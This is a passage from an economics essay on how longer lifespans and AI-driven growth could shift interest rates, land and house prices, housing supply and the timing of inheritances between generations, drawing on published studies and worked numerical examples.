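Comparing age groups in a single year can mislead, because today's 25-year-olds will be 65 in forty years, and a high return that lasted would help them too. At 2 per cent interest, a worker who retires at 65 must save 19 per cent of each year's wage for the money to last to age 82, and 33 per cent for it to last to 112. At 4 per cent interest, 18 per cent is enough to last to 112, so two extra points would pay for all thirty added years. Rachel's AI scenario adds only one point, which would lower the share from 33 to 25 per cent. Higher rates would also make mortgages more expensive for people who have yet to buy a home.

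If longer lives pushed interest rates down instead, the young would more clearly lose. An asset that pays 1,000 a year is worth 25,000 when the rate is 4 per cent and 50,000 when it is 2 per cent. A fall from 4 to 2 per cent would therefore double both the price a retiree who already owned the asset could sell it for and the amount a young worker had to save to buy it. A retiree who kept the asset would be no worse off, though her income would stay the same.

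People who already own assets can therefore gain in both situations, through higher income when AI investment dominates and through higher asset prices when saving for old age dominates. Some owners would lose, such as those holding long-term bonds with fixed payments when interest rates rise. But most of the risk falls on people who start with only their wages, because they need both good pay and a good return to catch up.

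Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled long-run wages in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. He assumed that this power keeps growing without limit. Firms would then pay a worker no more than it costs to have computers do the same work. Wages would stay positive, and on average be higher than before AGI, but they would stop rising with output. Further growth would come from computing power, so labour's share of income would approach zero and nearly all income would go to the owners of the computers.

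Labour's share might not approach zero for a long time, because computing power would first have to grow enormously. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. Even at the low end, eight billion brains together would have tens of thousands of times the computing power of all those computers. Labour's share could start falling much sooner, and a young person without assets would then have a reasonable living standard but a shrinking share of what the economy produces. A family's existing wealth would matter more with each decade, especially if large fortunes can keep growing for as long as their owners live.

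Ownership might matter less if savings always paid for new machines. In Wabenga Yango's model they do, so saving for a longer retirement raises wages, because workers with more equipment produce more. But when savers buy land, the supply doesn't grow, and their extra demand mostly raises the price for the next buyer.

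## Would land become more expensive?

A site's land rent is what it earns, or would earn, in a year because of its location, apart from any building on it. Somebody who buys the site collects this rent and, if rents are rising, also owns something that is worth a little more each year. Suppose that rents and land prices both grow at a rate *g*. The buyer's yearly return is then the rent divided by the price, plus *g*. Buyers bid up the price until that return is no better than the interest rate *i* they could earn elsewhere, so

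price = land rent / (*i* − *g*).

With a rent of 10,000, an interest rate of 5 per cent and rent growth of 2 per cent, the price of the land is 10,000/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 333,000. Longer lives and AI would push the interest rate in opposite directions, and AI could also make rents grow faster.

| | Interest rate | Rent growth | Price of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 2% | 333,000 |
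| Saving for longer lives lowers the interest rate | 4% | 2% | 500,000 |
| AI investment raises the interest rate | 6% | 2% | 250,000 |
| A strong AI boom raises both | 8% | 3% | 200,000 |

In the last row the price falls although rents grow faster, because the interest rate rises by three percentage points and rent growth by only one. At 8 per cent interest, rents would have to grow by 5 per cent a year to keep the price at 333,000. Land becomes more expensive if the gap between the interest rate and rent growth narrows, and cheaper if it widens.

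Land prices also depend on how long the change lasts. If the strong boom ended after ten years and both rates returned to their starting values, the site would be worth about 283,000 when the boom began, rather than 200,000, because most of its value comes from rents after those ten years. If AI investment raises interest rates before longer lives lower them, land could become cheaper for some years and then much more expensive, unless buyers expect the later fall in interest rates.

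The interest rate in the formula is the return that land buyers require, which is higher than the safe rate on government bonds, partly because land is risky to own. Hirano and Stiglitz (2024) point out in *Credit, Land Speculation, and Long-Run Economic Growth* that American government debt has paid less than the growth rate of the economy over the past century. If land buyers had accepted that return while rents kept pace with the economy, the formula would have made land infinitely expensive. A safe rate near zero, which Rachel expects by 2050, would therefore raise land prices without making them infinite.

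British flats make it possible to measure the gap directly. About 97 per cent of them are leaseholds, according to NBER's *Estimates of Long-Term Yields from UK Housing Markets*, so the occupier owns the right to live there for a fixed number of years and can pay to extend it. An owner who adds 90 years to a lease with 70 left is buying the right to live there between 70 and 160 years from now. Those extra years add only about 3 per cent to the value of the flat if the gap is 5 per cent, but about a sixth if it is 2.7 per cent.

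*Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2024) uses thousands of lease extensions since 2000 to estimate the gap, defined as the safe rate plus a risk premium, minus expected price growth. The gap stayed at around 5 per cent until the 2008 recession, then fell to 2.7 per cent by 2024. If rent doesn't change, a fall of that size raises the price of a home by 85 per cent. The gap fell further in places where the supply of homes responds little to prices. These figures can't show how much of the fall came from ageing, but they do show that buyers' long-run expectations can change enough to nearly double prices within twenty years.

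A larger population would raise the rent itself. With constant births, the fast case eventually adds 37 per cent to a country's population. If the extra people earned as much as everybody else and spent as much on land, rents and land prices would both end up 37 per cent higher than otherwise. Part of the price increase would come long before the population grew. If buyers became sure that rents would rise by 37 per cent gradually over forty years, the price of the site would immediately jump from 333,000 to about 402,000.

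Low fertility weakens this effect. In the fast case, the extra demand for land would rise and then fall with the population. In the slow case, longer lives would only slow a fall in demand.

### Who gets the gain

Unlike machines, land does not become more plentiful when its price rises, so the gain goes to whoever owns it when expectations change. Suppose the widow's house stands on the 333,000 site when buyers realise the interest rate will stay at 4 per cent instead of 5. The site's price rises to 500,000, and she gains 167,000. The younger doctor who buys the site the next morning pays 500,000 for the same 10,000 a year and earns an ordinary return. A tenant is no worse off, because the rent has not changed. If the price had risen because more people were competing for the same sites, the tenant's rent would have risen too.

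Hirano and Stiglitz built an overlapping-generations model in which a rise in land prices also harms people not yet born. Some of the young are entrepreneurs, who borrow to buy machines or land, and the rest are workers, who lend. Wages grow as the economy accumulates machines. Buying land only passes an existing site from an old person to a young one, so entrepreneurs can't spend that money on machines.

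If banks begin to lend more against land, its price jumps at once, and the old entrepreneurs who own it make an unexpected profit. People who are young at that moment neither gain nor lose, because the number of existing machines has already set their wages, and their investments earn the same return as before. But the economy then grows more slowly, and everybody born later earns less than they otherwise would. Hirano and Stiglitz call the change "almost Pareto inferior", meaning that it harms almost everybody and helps only the landowners who were old when it happened.

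The result holds when land contributes little to production. In some of Hirano and Stiglitz's numerical examples, industrial progress also makes land much more productive, and easier borrowing against land then speeds up growth. They cite some evidence for the harmful case from Müller and Verner, who found in data on 117 countries since 1940 that lending booms in construction and real estate tended to precede slower growth, while booms in lending to manufacturers preceded faster growth.

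Longer lives would probably lower interest rates, though they would not loosen credit. In the model, lower interest rates also raise land prices and slow growth if people can borrow more against land than against machines, as homebuyers with mortgages usually can. But the model assumes that world markets set the interest rate. If rates fell because people were saving more for old age, some of the extra saving would pay for machines, and later cohorts might not lose. The first owners would get a windfall either way, because the price of land jumps as soon as expectations change.

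### The record since 1870, and after the plague

Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017), in *No Price Like Home*, collected house prices for 14 advanced economies between 1870 and 2012. After inflation, prices changed little until the middle of the twentieth century and then rose steeply. To find out how much of this came from land, they treated the price of a house as a combination of the price of land and the cost of construction:

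house price ∝ (land price)^α × (construction cost)^(1 − α),

where α is land's share of the value of a house, which they took to be about a half. Between 1950 and 2012 house prices rose to 3.3 times their earlier level, while construction costs rose to only 1.5 times theirs. Land must therefore have risen to about 7.5 times its earlier price.

On this calculation, land accounts for 84 per cent of the rise in house prices. The figure is 76 per cent if land makes up a quarter of a house's value and 92 per cent if it makes up three quarters, so land accounts for most of the rise in either case. In the four countries where Knoll and colleagues could compare their calculated land prices with recorded ones, the two moved closely together.

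Land has not always become more expensive as countries grew. From the late nineteenth century to the First World War, its price stayed roughly constant although populations and incomes rose substantially. It then fell between the wars and did not return to its 1913 level until the 1970s. Railways, trams and cars probably explain part of this, because they brought more land within reach of cities. Driverless cars or remote work could do the same, which would hold down the price of sites near the centre.

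The Black Death offers a test of the opposite case, a large fall in population. Between 1347 and 1352 the plague killed 30 to 50 per cent of the population of Europe and the Middle East, according to a review quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of the Black Death* (2022). The amount of land stayed the same, so each surviving worker had far more of it. If scarcity sets prices, land should have become cheaper and labour more expensive.

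In England, land rents fell after the Black Death, and by the fifteenth century farm wages were roughly 64 per cent higher than before it, after allowing for prices. Wages began to rise only in the 1370s, plausibly because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 had made it illegal to pay more than the old rates. In their review, *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) found that incomes rose across Europe at first but stayed high only in some places. They also link the plague to the end of serfdom in western Europe. The ratio of people to land evidently mattered a great deal, but so did laws about who could bargain for what.

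The plague is good evidence that land values move with population, but a poor guide to how much they would rise if people lived much longer. It killed a third or more of the population within five years, while the fast case would add 37 per cent over many decades, which leaves time to build housing and extend railways. Medieval land was also valuable mainly for growing food. Most of the land in dispute between generations today is valuable because of what is near it, and extra people make a city site more useful as well as scarcer.

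### Land priced above the value of its rents

The formula at the start of this section assumes that prices and rents grow at the same rate. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (Hirano and Toda, 2024) argues that prices could grow faster than rents for a very long time. The paper calls land overvalued when it costs more than all its future rents are worth today. Buyers pay the extra because they expect to sell to the next generation, and in the model this expectation is correct.

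Their model again has two ages. Young people work, save a fixed share of their wages by buying land, and sell it when they are old. The price of land therefore grows as fast as wages. Rents grow more slowly under two conditions:

- Work becomes more productive faster than land does.
- Producers can replace land with other things fairly easily, so that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above 1. If land then becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to labour, producers cut the amount of land they use per worker by more than 1 per cent.

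In the simplest version, land rents relative to wages change in proportion to (*A*<sub>H</sub>/*A*<sub>X</sub>)^(1/σ − 1), where *A*<sub>H</sub> is the productivity of labour and *A*<sub>X</sub> the productivity of land. If σ is 1.25, the exponent is −0.2, and each doubling of labour's productivity relative to land's lowers rents relative to wages by about 13 per cent. The theorem is that land must be overvalued, with a price above the value of its rents in every possible outcome, if the sum of this expression over all future periods is finite. The sum is finite if labour's productivity keeps growing faster than land's at a steady rate.

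The difference in growth rates adds up slowly. If wages and land prices grow by 3 per cent a year and rents by 2 per cent, a site that costs 33 times its yearly rent today will cost 54 times its yearly rent in fifty years. A young buyer would have to pay more and more for the same rental income.

The published version, *Unbalanced growth and land overvaluation* (2025), explains that σ plausibly exceeds 1 in cities because builders can create more floor space on the same site by building higher. Hirano and Toda cite estimates of σ for building production, which are 1.16 for homes and 1.39 for commercial property in one Pennsylvania county, and about 1.25 in Chicago and Berlin. Rules that forbid taller buildings would make land harder to replace.

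AI could easily make growth more uneven. If it speeds up software and drug design much more than it raises crop yields, the productivity condition holds more strongly. In the urban version of the model, the outcome depends on how fast construction improves relative to land. Robots that made tall buildings cheap to build would therefore tend to push land prices further above the value of rents, because each site's rent would lag behind while people kept saving by buying land.

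A serious difficulty in applying the theorem to AI is that buyers in the model pay out of their wages. If AI moved income from wages to the owners of computers, as Restrepo expects in the long run, the young might not be able to keep bidding up the price. A companion paper, *Housing Bubbles with Phase Transitions* (Hirano and Toda, 2024), supports this worry. In its model, the price of homes relative to the value of their rents depends on the incomes of young buyers relative to those of old sellers. When the income ratio is low, homes cost what their rents are worth, and when it is high, they must cost more. In between, either can happen, depending on what people expect.

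Expectations of higher incomes can also raise house prices before incomes rise. In the model, if young people expect AI to make their generation rich, house prices immediately rise above the value of rents, then collapse if that wealth doesn't materialize. First-time buyers would therefore pay high prices if they bought while hopes about AI were exaggerated.

Longer lives might keep land prices high even if young people's wages fell behind. In these models, only the young buy land, because everyone else is near the end of life. But a healthy 80-year-old who expects to live to 112 might well buy land, and could pay for it with the income from her shares. The overvaluation could also be in other assets. Hirano and Toda point out that when people can also save in shares, gold or cryptocurrency, the model determines the total overvaluation but not how it is divided among the assets.

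### Would land absorb the gains from AI?

The argument that landowners would gain most from AI rests on land staying scarce. At present, labour limits what an economy can produce, because more machines are of little use without people to operate them. If robots and software could do all the work, firms could increase both machines and the labour to run them, and land would be one of the few things nobody could make more of. Producers would compete for it, and its owners could charge more and more.

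Housing could leave workers worse off even if they kept their jobs and could buy as many manufactured goods as before. Richer people would outbid them for homes near the city centre, so workers would have to live further out and commute for longer.

The strength of this effect depends on the same elasticity that the theorem does. Suppose land earns 5 per cent of national income today, and everything else used in production (workers, robots, buildings and software) grows tenfold while the amount of land stays the same. A standard production function with a constant elasticity gives these results.

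| Elasticity of substitution between land and everything else | Total output | Land's share of income | Total land rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (land is hard to replace) | 6.9 times today's | 34% | 48 times today's |
| 1 | 8.9 times | 5% | 8.9 times |
| 1.25 (land is fairly easy to replace) | 9.1 times | 3% | 5.9 times |

Land receives a large part of the gains only in the first row, but rents rise a lot in every row, even where land's share of income falls. If wages stopped growing with output, a sixfold increase in rents would be enough to make good locations unaffordable for anyone whose only income was a wage.

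In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect land to matter much less for a long time. Natural resources, not counting urban land, earn about 5 per cent of world income, and this share shows few signs of rising. They accept that it would presumably approach 100 per cent if people eventually filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, but they think this is probably a long way off.

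Trammell and Patel also argue that an ordinary house is worse placed than almost any other asset to gain from automation. Nobody needs it to make computers, robots or energy. The very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they won't compete for the houses around Kansas City. Land is cheap where few people live. The price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value therefore comes from the building, which wears out and goes out of date, or from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less over time.

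Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, so how its price changes relative to other assets affects inequality. If company shares rose much faster than ordinary houses, a family whose only asset was its home would fall behind the owners of AI firms, even if the home gained value.

Knoll and colleagues' figures partly support the point about buildings, which may hold in the United States but not in Australia or Japan. Around 2010, land made up only 38 per cent of the value of housing in the United States and 37 per cent in Germany, but 53 per cent in Canada and the Netherlands, 54 per cent in Britain, 59 per cent in France, 71 per cent in Australia and 77 per cent in Japan.

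These shares don't settle the dispute, because the value of urban land is largely the value of being near other people. Trammell and Patel agree that nearness makes urban land valuable, but they forecast that it will lose its value, which is the weakest part of their argument. People who no longer had to work would not need to live near an office, so some commuter suburbs could become cheaper. But these people might still want to live near their families, friends, hospitals and theatres, and they would have more money to spend on it once AI had made most other goods cheap.

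The elasticity estimates also come from homes and offices, where builders can use less land by adding floors. Solar power can't save land this way, because stacking panels doesn't catch more sunlight. If AI's demand for energy grew enough to require a substantial part of the earth's surface, land could become much harder to replace, and the first row of the table would be the better guide. Data centres today use far too little land to have this effect.

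Over the next few decades, the widow's house near the centre of a large city is therefore much more likely to rise sharply in price than a similar house in a shrinking town. Longer lives would mean more people wanted to live there, and hardly any of them could buy the site until she died or moved. But a city can fit many more households on the same land if it lets builders replace houses with flats.

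## Who would live in the houses?

A young household that wants a home of its own can move into one that builders have just finished, or one that its last occupants have left for good. Ordinary moves don't add to the supply, because a couple who sell one house to buy another take a home off the market for each one they put on it. So in any year,

homes for new households = homes built + homes freed by deaths + homes freed by moves into care or in with relatives − homes demolished or kept as second homes.

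As people live longer and stay healthier, fewer homes become vacant because their occupants die or move into care. Unless builders make up the difference, more young people will go on living with parents or flatmates. Downsizing doesn't change the number of homes available, but it frees bedrooms. If a widow swaps a four-bedroom house for a small flat, a family of five can move into the house.

### How much more would builders have to build?

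American builders completed 1,488,700 homes in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Privately-Owned Housing Units Completed* series.

The number of homes freed by deaths is less certain. Engelhardt (2022), in *Who Will Buy the Baby Boomers' Homes When They Leave Them?*, used interviews with the relatives of nearly 13,000 people who had died. He estimated that of the 2.6 million Americans over 50 who died in 2019, 1 million were renters, half a million left their home to a surviving spouse, and the other 1.1 million each left a home with no surviving owner.

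The housing analyst Eric Finnigan gave Fortune (2024) a lower figure of about 800,000 homes a year. His team found that it takes about four deaths to put one home up for sale, because partners and children often keep it, and there are a little over 3 million deaths a year. *Household and New Housing Unit Demand Projections for 2025–2035 and 2035–2045*, a Harvard study by McCue (2025), gives a higher figure. It projects that the number of households headed by people who were 60 or over in 2025 will fall from 52 million to 36 million by 2035, or by 1.6 million a year. The decline is mainly because of deaths, but it includes rented homes and some moves into care.

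The deaths formula gives 20 per cent fewer deaths a year in the slow case and 75 per cent fewer in the fast case. The table shows how many extra homes builders would have to finish each year to make up for the homes that deaths no longer free, with the increase over 2025 completions in brackets.

| Homes freed each year at today's death rates | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million (Finnigan) | 160,000 (11%) | 600,000 (40%) |
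| 1.1 million (Engelhardt) | 220,000 (15%) | 825,000 (55%) |
| 1.6 million (McCue) | 320,000 (21%) | 1,200,000 (81%) |

McCue's count is the best guide, because a young household can also rent the home of a tenant who has died. It is also consistent with the population growth in the fast case. Over forty years, 1.2 million homes a year add up to 48 million, or 36 per cent of the 134 million households McCue counts in 2025, while the fast case enlarges a population with constant births by 37 per cent.

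The United States could probably manage the slow case. McCue estimated that slower population growth would reduce the need for new homes to 11.3 million between 2025 and 2035, or 1.13 million a year. Adding the slow case's 320,000 a year gives 1.45 million, slightly less than builders completed in 2025. But McCue's estimate leaves out any existing shortage, and building had slowed to an annual rate of 1.27 million completions in October 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau.

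The fast case would require about 2.3 million homes a year for four decades. Builders averaged 1.7 million a year in the 2000s, which included a housing boom. They completed about 2.1 million in 1973, when the country had far fewer people, but they have never kept up that pace for a decade.

In the slow case, young Americans might not notice that anything had changed. The property website Zillow expected owners over 60 to release 1.17 million homes a year between 2027 and 2037, up from 920,000 in the decade before, as baby boomers die. A 20 per cent cut would lower that to about 940,000, so younger households would miss most of the expected increase but still see about as many homes released each year as before.

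### Healthier owners stay longer

Engelhardt found that about 84 per cent of Americans own their home at 65. The share falls slowly until the late seventies and then quickly, to 7 per cent at 103. People leave because they fall ill, lose a partner or can no longer manage the stairs. In the fast case, a 95-year-old would be about as healthy as a 65-year-old is now, and probably about as likely to own a home.

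Moves into care would then become rarer, along with deaths. If the age at which people need care rises by three quarters of a year each year, the formula for deaths also applies to care, and 75 per cent fewer people enter it each year. If a medicine only kept frail people alive, more people would instead spend their last years in care, and their homes would become free before they died.

Older Americans have already begun to stay in their homes longer. McCue notes that the oldest have become more likely to run their own household and less likely to live in a nursing home. Freddie Mac's *While Seniors Age in Place, Millennials Wait Longer* (2019) found the same among people born after 1931, whose decision to stay keeps homes off the market.

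Small changes in this behaviour have large effects. In 2022, Engelhardt forecast a surplus of about 250,000 homes a year over the next decade as older owners aged and died. His 2024 update of *Who Will Buy the Baby Boomers’ Homes When They Leave Them?* instead forecast a shortage, starting at about 250,000 homes a year and growing. The forecast changed mainly because more people over 70 owned their homes than the older data had implied. By 2022 there were about 7 million more owners between 50 and 85 than in 2015, partly because that age group had grown. Engelhardt thinks this surely contributed to rising prices, but he cautions that nobody understands well why older people are staying. They may have better pensions, want to leave the house to their children, or wish to avoid tax on the sale.

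Many older owners like where they live. In a survey by the mortgage company Fannie Mae, 56 per cent did not intend to sell, and only 17 per cent had sold or planned to, according to Mortgage Professional's *Housing supply crunch may worsen as older homeowners opt to stay*. Their reasons included affection for the house, ties to the neighbourhood and the satisfaction of having no debt. Thirty more years of good health would not weaken any of these reasons.

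### Who owns the homes now

In 2022, people over 60 made up 29 per cent of American adults but 44 per cent of homeowners, according to Florida Realtors' *Older Homeowners Feel Confident Aging in Place* (2024). The property company Redfin calculated in 2024 that baby boomers whose children had left home owned 28 per cent of homes with three or more bedrooms, twice the share owned by millennials with children.

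First-time buyers have become much older. Their median age rose from 29 in 1981 to 33 in 2021 and 40 in 2025, according to the National Association of Realtors' yearly survey, reported in Bloomberg's *US Median First-Time Homebuyer Age Now at Record-High of 40* (2025). It was still 40 in 2026, according to *First-time buyer share inches up as cash purchases hit record* (Once, 2026). First-time buyers made 22 per cent of purchases, about half their usual share before 2008. The median repeat buyer was 62, so younger people were often bidding against people who already had a house to sell.

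Longer lives cannot explain most of this. The median rose by seven years between 2021 and 2025, when house prices and mortgage rates jumped. Life expectancy rose much less, and mainly because it was recovering from the pandemic. In Lichtenberg (2026), *The real generation gap is about expectations*, Joe Coughlin, founder of the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed to delays in other stages of life, such as finding a partner and leaving home. The survey also covers only the 7,125 buyers who answered it, and they may be older than buyers in general.

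The effect of waiting for an inheritance is visible in one small group, though. A tenth of first-time buyers paid the whole price in cash in 2026, and 28 per cent of these cash buyers had used an inheritance. The median age of the cash buyers was 54, compared with 38 for first-time buyers who took out a mortgage. Jessica Lautz, the association's deputy chief economist, attributes the cash buyers' late age to longer lives, which mean that heirs are now often middle-aged.

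### Taxes and loans that discourage moving

Some owners would like to move but would lose money if they did, a problem economists call lock-in. Proposition 13, which Californian voters approved in 1978, limits property tax to about 1 per cent of a home's assessed value. The assessed value starts at the purchase price and can rise by at most 2 per cent a year until somebody buys the home, when it resets to the new purchase price.

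Suppose the widow lives in California and bought her house for $200,000 at 42, and that prices rise by 5 per cent a year. When she is 82, the house is worth $1.4 million. She pays about $4,400 a year in tax, while somebody who bought the house next door that year would pay $14,100. Under the original rules, she would pay $7,000 if she moved to a flat worth half as much as her house. The longer she stayed, the more moving would raise her tax. At 112 she would pay $8,000 on her house, and a new neighbour would pay $61,000.

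Nada Wasi and Michelle White measured the effect in *Property Tax Limitations and Mobility* (2005) by comparing California with other states between 1970 and 2000. Californian owners stayed about one year longer on average than they otherwise would have. The increase was about a tenth of a year in inland cities such as Bakersfield, where the tax saving was only about $110 a year, and two to three years around San Francisco, where owners saved thousands. Renters also stayed about ten months longer, perhaps because fewer homes came up for sale.

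California later let owners aged 55 and over take their low tax assessment to a new home of equal or lower value. In *You Can Take It With You* (2010), Fernando Ferreira found that owners aged 55 were about 25 per cent more likely to move than owners aged 54. People change little between those two birthdays, so this is strong evidence that the tax had been discouraging them from moving.

Cheap mortgages have a similar effect. Most American borrowers fix their interest rate for up to thirty years and cannot take the loan with them when they move. Someone who borrowed at 3 per cent in 2021 and moved in 2024 had to replace that loan with one at about 7 per cent. Only 4.06 million existing homes were sold in 2024, the fewest since 1995. *The State of the Nation's Housing 2025* (Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies, 2025) attributes this partly to owners keeping their cheap loans.

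Economists at the Federal Housing Finance Agency estimated in *The Lock-In Effect of Rising Mortgage Rates* (2024) that each percentage point by which current mortgage rates exceed an owner's rate makes a sale 18 per cent less likely. If an owner normally has a 5 per cent chance of selling each year, the average stay is twenty years, and a lasting one-point gap would lengthen that to about 24 years. Julia Fonseca and Lu Liu found a similar effect in credit records in *Mortgage Lock-In, Mobility, and Labor Reallocation* (2024), with each point reducing moves by 9 per cent over the whole period they studied and by 16 per cent between 2022 and 2024.

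Mortgage lock-in mostly affects people in the middle of life, and it fades as they pay off the loan or as rates fall. In a long-lived society, it would matter less than a tax break that grows with every year an owner stays. Both kinds of lock-in reduce the total supply less than the fall in sales suggests, because most owners who don't sell also don't buy. The main harm is that people stay in homes that no longer suit them.

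### Is the number of homes really fixed?

The amount of land is fixed, but builders can add homes when prices rise. The supply elasticity of housing measures how strongly they respond. Albert Saiz estimated this elasticity for large American cities in *The Geographic Determinants of Housing Supply* (2010), using satellite data on water and steep slopes together with a survey of local building rules. Aida Caldera and Åsa Johansson compared it across countries in *The Price Responsiveness of Housing Supply in OECD Countries* (2013).

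Suppose longer lives raise the demand for homes by 10 per cent, and people want 0.7 per cent less housing for each 1 per cent rise in prices. If the supply elasticity is *e*, prices rise by about 10/(*e* + 0.7) per cent.

| Place | Supply elasticity | Rise in prices | Rise in number of homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wichita, Kansas | 5.45 | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| Average large American city | 1.75 | 4.1% | 7.1% |
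| San Francisco | 0.66 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Britain | 0.40 | 9.1% | 3.6% |
| Netherlands | 0.19 | 11.2% | 2.1% |

Builders in Wichita supply nearly all the housing that people want, while in the Netherlands extra demand mostly raises prices and some households go without. The same life-extending medicine could therefore make housing a serious problem between generations in one country and a minor one in another.

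*Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth Across U.S. Cities* (2025), by Schuyler Louie, John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland, casts doubt on such comparisons. Between 2000 and 2020, a given rise in a city's incomes came with the same growth in house prices, the number of homes and population, whether or not economists had classed the city's housing supply as constrained. If the paper is right, San Francisco and Wichita differ less than the table implies. But the result concerns differences between American cities, and does not show that building more homes would leave prices unchanged.

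Auckland offers a more direct test. In 2016 the city allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land. In *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (2023), Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips compared areas where the rules changed with areas where they did not. They estimated that the reform led to permits for about 21,800 additional homes in five years, roughly 4 per cent of the city's housing. In a separate study, Greenaway-McGrevy found that six years after the reform, rents for three-bedroom homes were about a quarter to a third lower than in a weighted mix of other New Zealand towns chosen to resemble Auckland.

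The extra building amounts to about 0.8 per cent of the housing stock a year, which is about the annual growth rate of a population that grows by 37 per cent over forty years. If Auckland's increase was real and a country could sustain it for four decades, builders could roughly keep up with population growth even in the fast case.

In *The Auckland Myth* (2023), Cameron Murray and Tim Helm disputed the estimate. Construction was already recovering before 2016, and they argued that the result depends on how fast it would have grown without the reform. Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips had allowed for this, and concluded that the earlier trend would have to be implausibly steep to explain away the effect. The reform probably increased building substantially, though by exactly how much is uncertain. Such a pace is also harder to sustain than to start, because builders use the easiest sites first.

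### Who objects to new homes?

Most cities have not followed Auckland, partly because of local objections. For *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of planning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston and matched the speakers to voter and property records. The speakers were older than other voters, more likely to be men and to own their homes, and had usually lived in the area longer. Nearly two thirds of the comments opposed new housing, and about 15 per cent supported it.

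Older residents have advantages in local government beyond these meetings. The legal scholar Noah Kazis argues that local government represents older citizens' interests disproportionately, according to *Introduction* (Alstott, Gluck and Rusyn, 2025), the opening chapter of a book on law and longer lives. The people who would live in a new block of flats often live elsewhere when a town decides whether to allow it, so they cannot vote there.

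Age may still not be the main obstacle. Michael Hankinson's *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (2018) found that renters in expensive cities often support more housing for the city as a whole but oppose it in their own neighbourhood, much as owners do. In *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing*, Clayton Nall, Christopher Elmendorf and Stan Oklobdzija asked Americans what would happen if a region's supply of homes suddenly grew by 10 per cent. Only 30 to 40 per cent expected prices and rents to fall. Nearly all the renters and most of the owners wanted housing to become cheaper. Many people therefore oppose building because they don't believe it would make housing cheaper.

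Homeowners of any age who expect to stay where they are have reasons to object to the noise, traffic and lost views from new building nearby. Longer lives would give a city more such people. A 75-year-old who expects to live in her street until 112 has as much at stake in what is built next door as a 45-year-old does today. But she would also gain more from new shops and a new railway line than a 75-year-old does today, because she would have longer to use them, and she would have time to see her grandchildren struggle to find a home.

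### The crash that never came

In 1989 the economists Gregory Mankiw and David Weil tried to predict American house prices from the population's ages. They used census data to estimate how much housing people wanted at each age, then multiplied by the number of people of that age. Estimated demand rose steeply when the baby boomers reached their twenties, and so did prices. Because the next generation was smaller, Mankiw and Weil predicted that prices would fall by 47 per cent over the 1990s and 2000s, after inflation. According to Engelhardt, prices instead rose by about 50 per cent between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s.

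One mistake was to use a comparison of old and young people in a single year to predict how the young would behave when they grew old. Older people in the census lived in cheaper housing partly because they had been poorer all their lives. Later studies that allowed for income, education and marriage found that demand for housing changes little with age, so the baby boomers did not give up much housing as they aged.

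Critics also objected that the prediction depended on how builders respond. If demand grows more slowly, builders can put up fewer homes, and prices need not fall. Canada had a similar baby boom, but house prices there moved differently, which suggests that the close match between ages and prices in the United States was partly a coincidence. Interest rates then fell for decades, partly because the population was ageing, and lower rates made homes worth more to buyers.

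The number of future 40-year-olds was known because they had already been born, but the forecast was wrong about how people would behave and what they would pay. Similarly, the figures for extra building in the fast case follow closely from the number of people alive, but any forecast of the resulting house prices would be much less reliable.

### Empty houses in Japan

Japan already combines very long lives with few births. Life expectancy is about 84, and the population has been falling since around 2010. The government's 2023 housing survey counted 9 million empty homes, almost one in seven. About 3.9 million of them were not for sale, for rent or used as second homes. Many are in villages and small towns that young people have left, and some heirs leave an old house standing because the tax on the land is much lower with a house on it.

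In central Tokyo, a new flat cost more than 110 million yen on average in 2023 and 2024, or roughly $750,000. Japan has plenty of houses but too few where people want to live. An empty farmhouse does little for a nurse who works in a Tokyo hospital. Tokyo has eased the shortage by building many homes, under national rules that give neighbours few ways to block a project, and its rents barely rose for most of the past thirty years. The recent jump in prices reflects cheap loans and higher construction costs as well as scarcity.

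Japan is a reasonable guide to the slow case in a country with low fertility. Many homes would become vacant, but mostly in places where few people want to live.

The fast case would bring a housing shortage, then a surplus. In the imaginary country with 1.5 children per woman, the population reaches 9.9 million after forty years and falls to 6.2 million over the next sixty. If builders built enough homes for the peak and nobody demolished any, more than a third would be empty by the end. The United States now loses fewer than 2 per cent of its homes per decade to demolition or other causes, on McCue's figures. Investors who foresaw the surplus might choose not to build during the shortage, which would then last until the long-lived owners began to die.

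## When would inheritances arrive, and how large would they be?

A child's age at inheritance is usually the parent's age at death minus the parent's age when the child was born. If parents have children at thirty, those children inherit at 52 today, and would inherit at 62 in the slow case and 82 in the fast case.

| | Parent dies at | Child is then | Grandchild is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| France around 1900 | 60 | 30 | a newborn |
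| Today | 82 | 52 | 22 |
| Slow case | 92 | 62 | 32 |
| Fast case | 112 | 82 | 52 |

The British royal family has already been through a change of this size. Elizabeth II became queen at 25, when her father died at 56. She lived to 96, so her son Charles was 73 when he became king.

Swedish tax records show that the same arithmetic applies to ordinary families. *Inheritance and wealth inequality* (Elinder, Erixson and Waldenström, 2018) covers 168,000 people who died between 2002 and 2004 and their 475,000 heirs. The deceased were 81 on average and the heirs 54, although four in ten heirs were not children of the deceased.

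In the no-ageing case, a parent and an adult child face the same risk of dying each year, so the parent is as likely to outlive the child as to die first and leave an inheritance.

### How much passes on in a year

The inheritance flow is the value that people pass on in a year, at death and by gift, as a share of national income. Piketty (2010), in *On the Long Run Evolution of Inheritance*, calculates it by multiplying three numbers:

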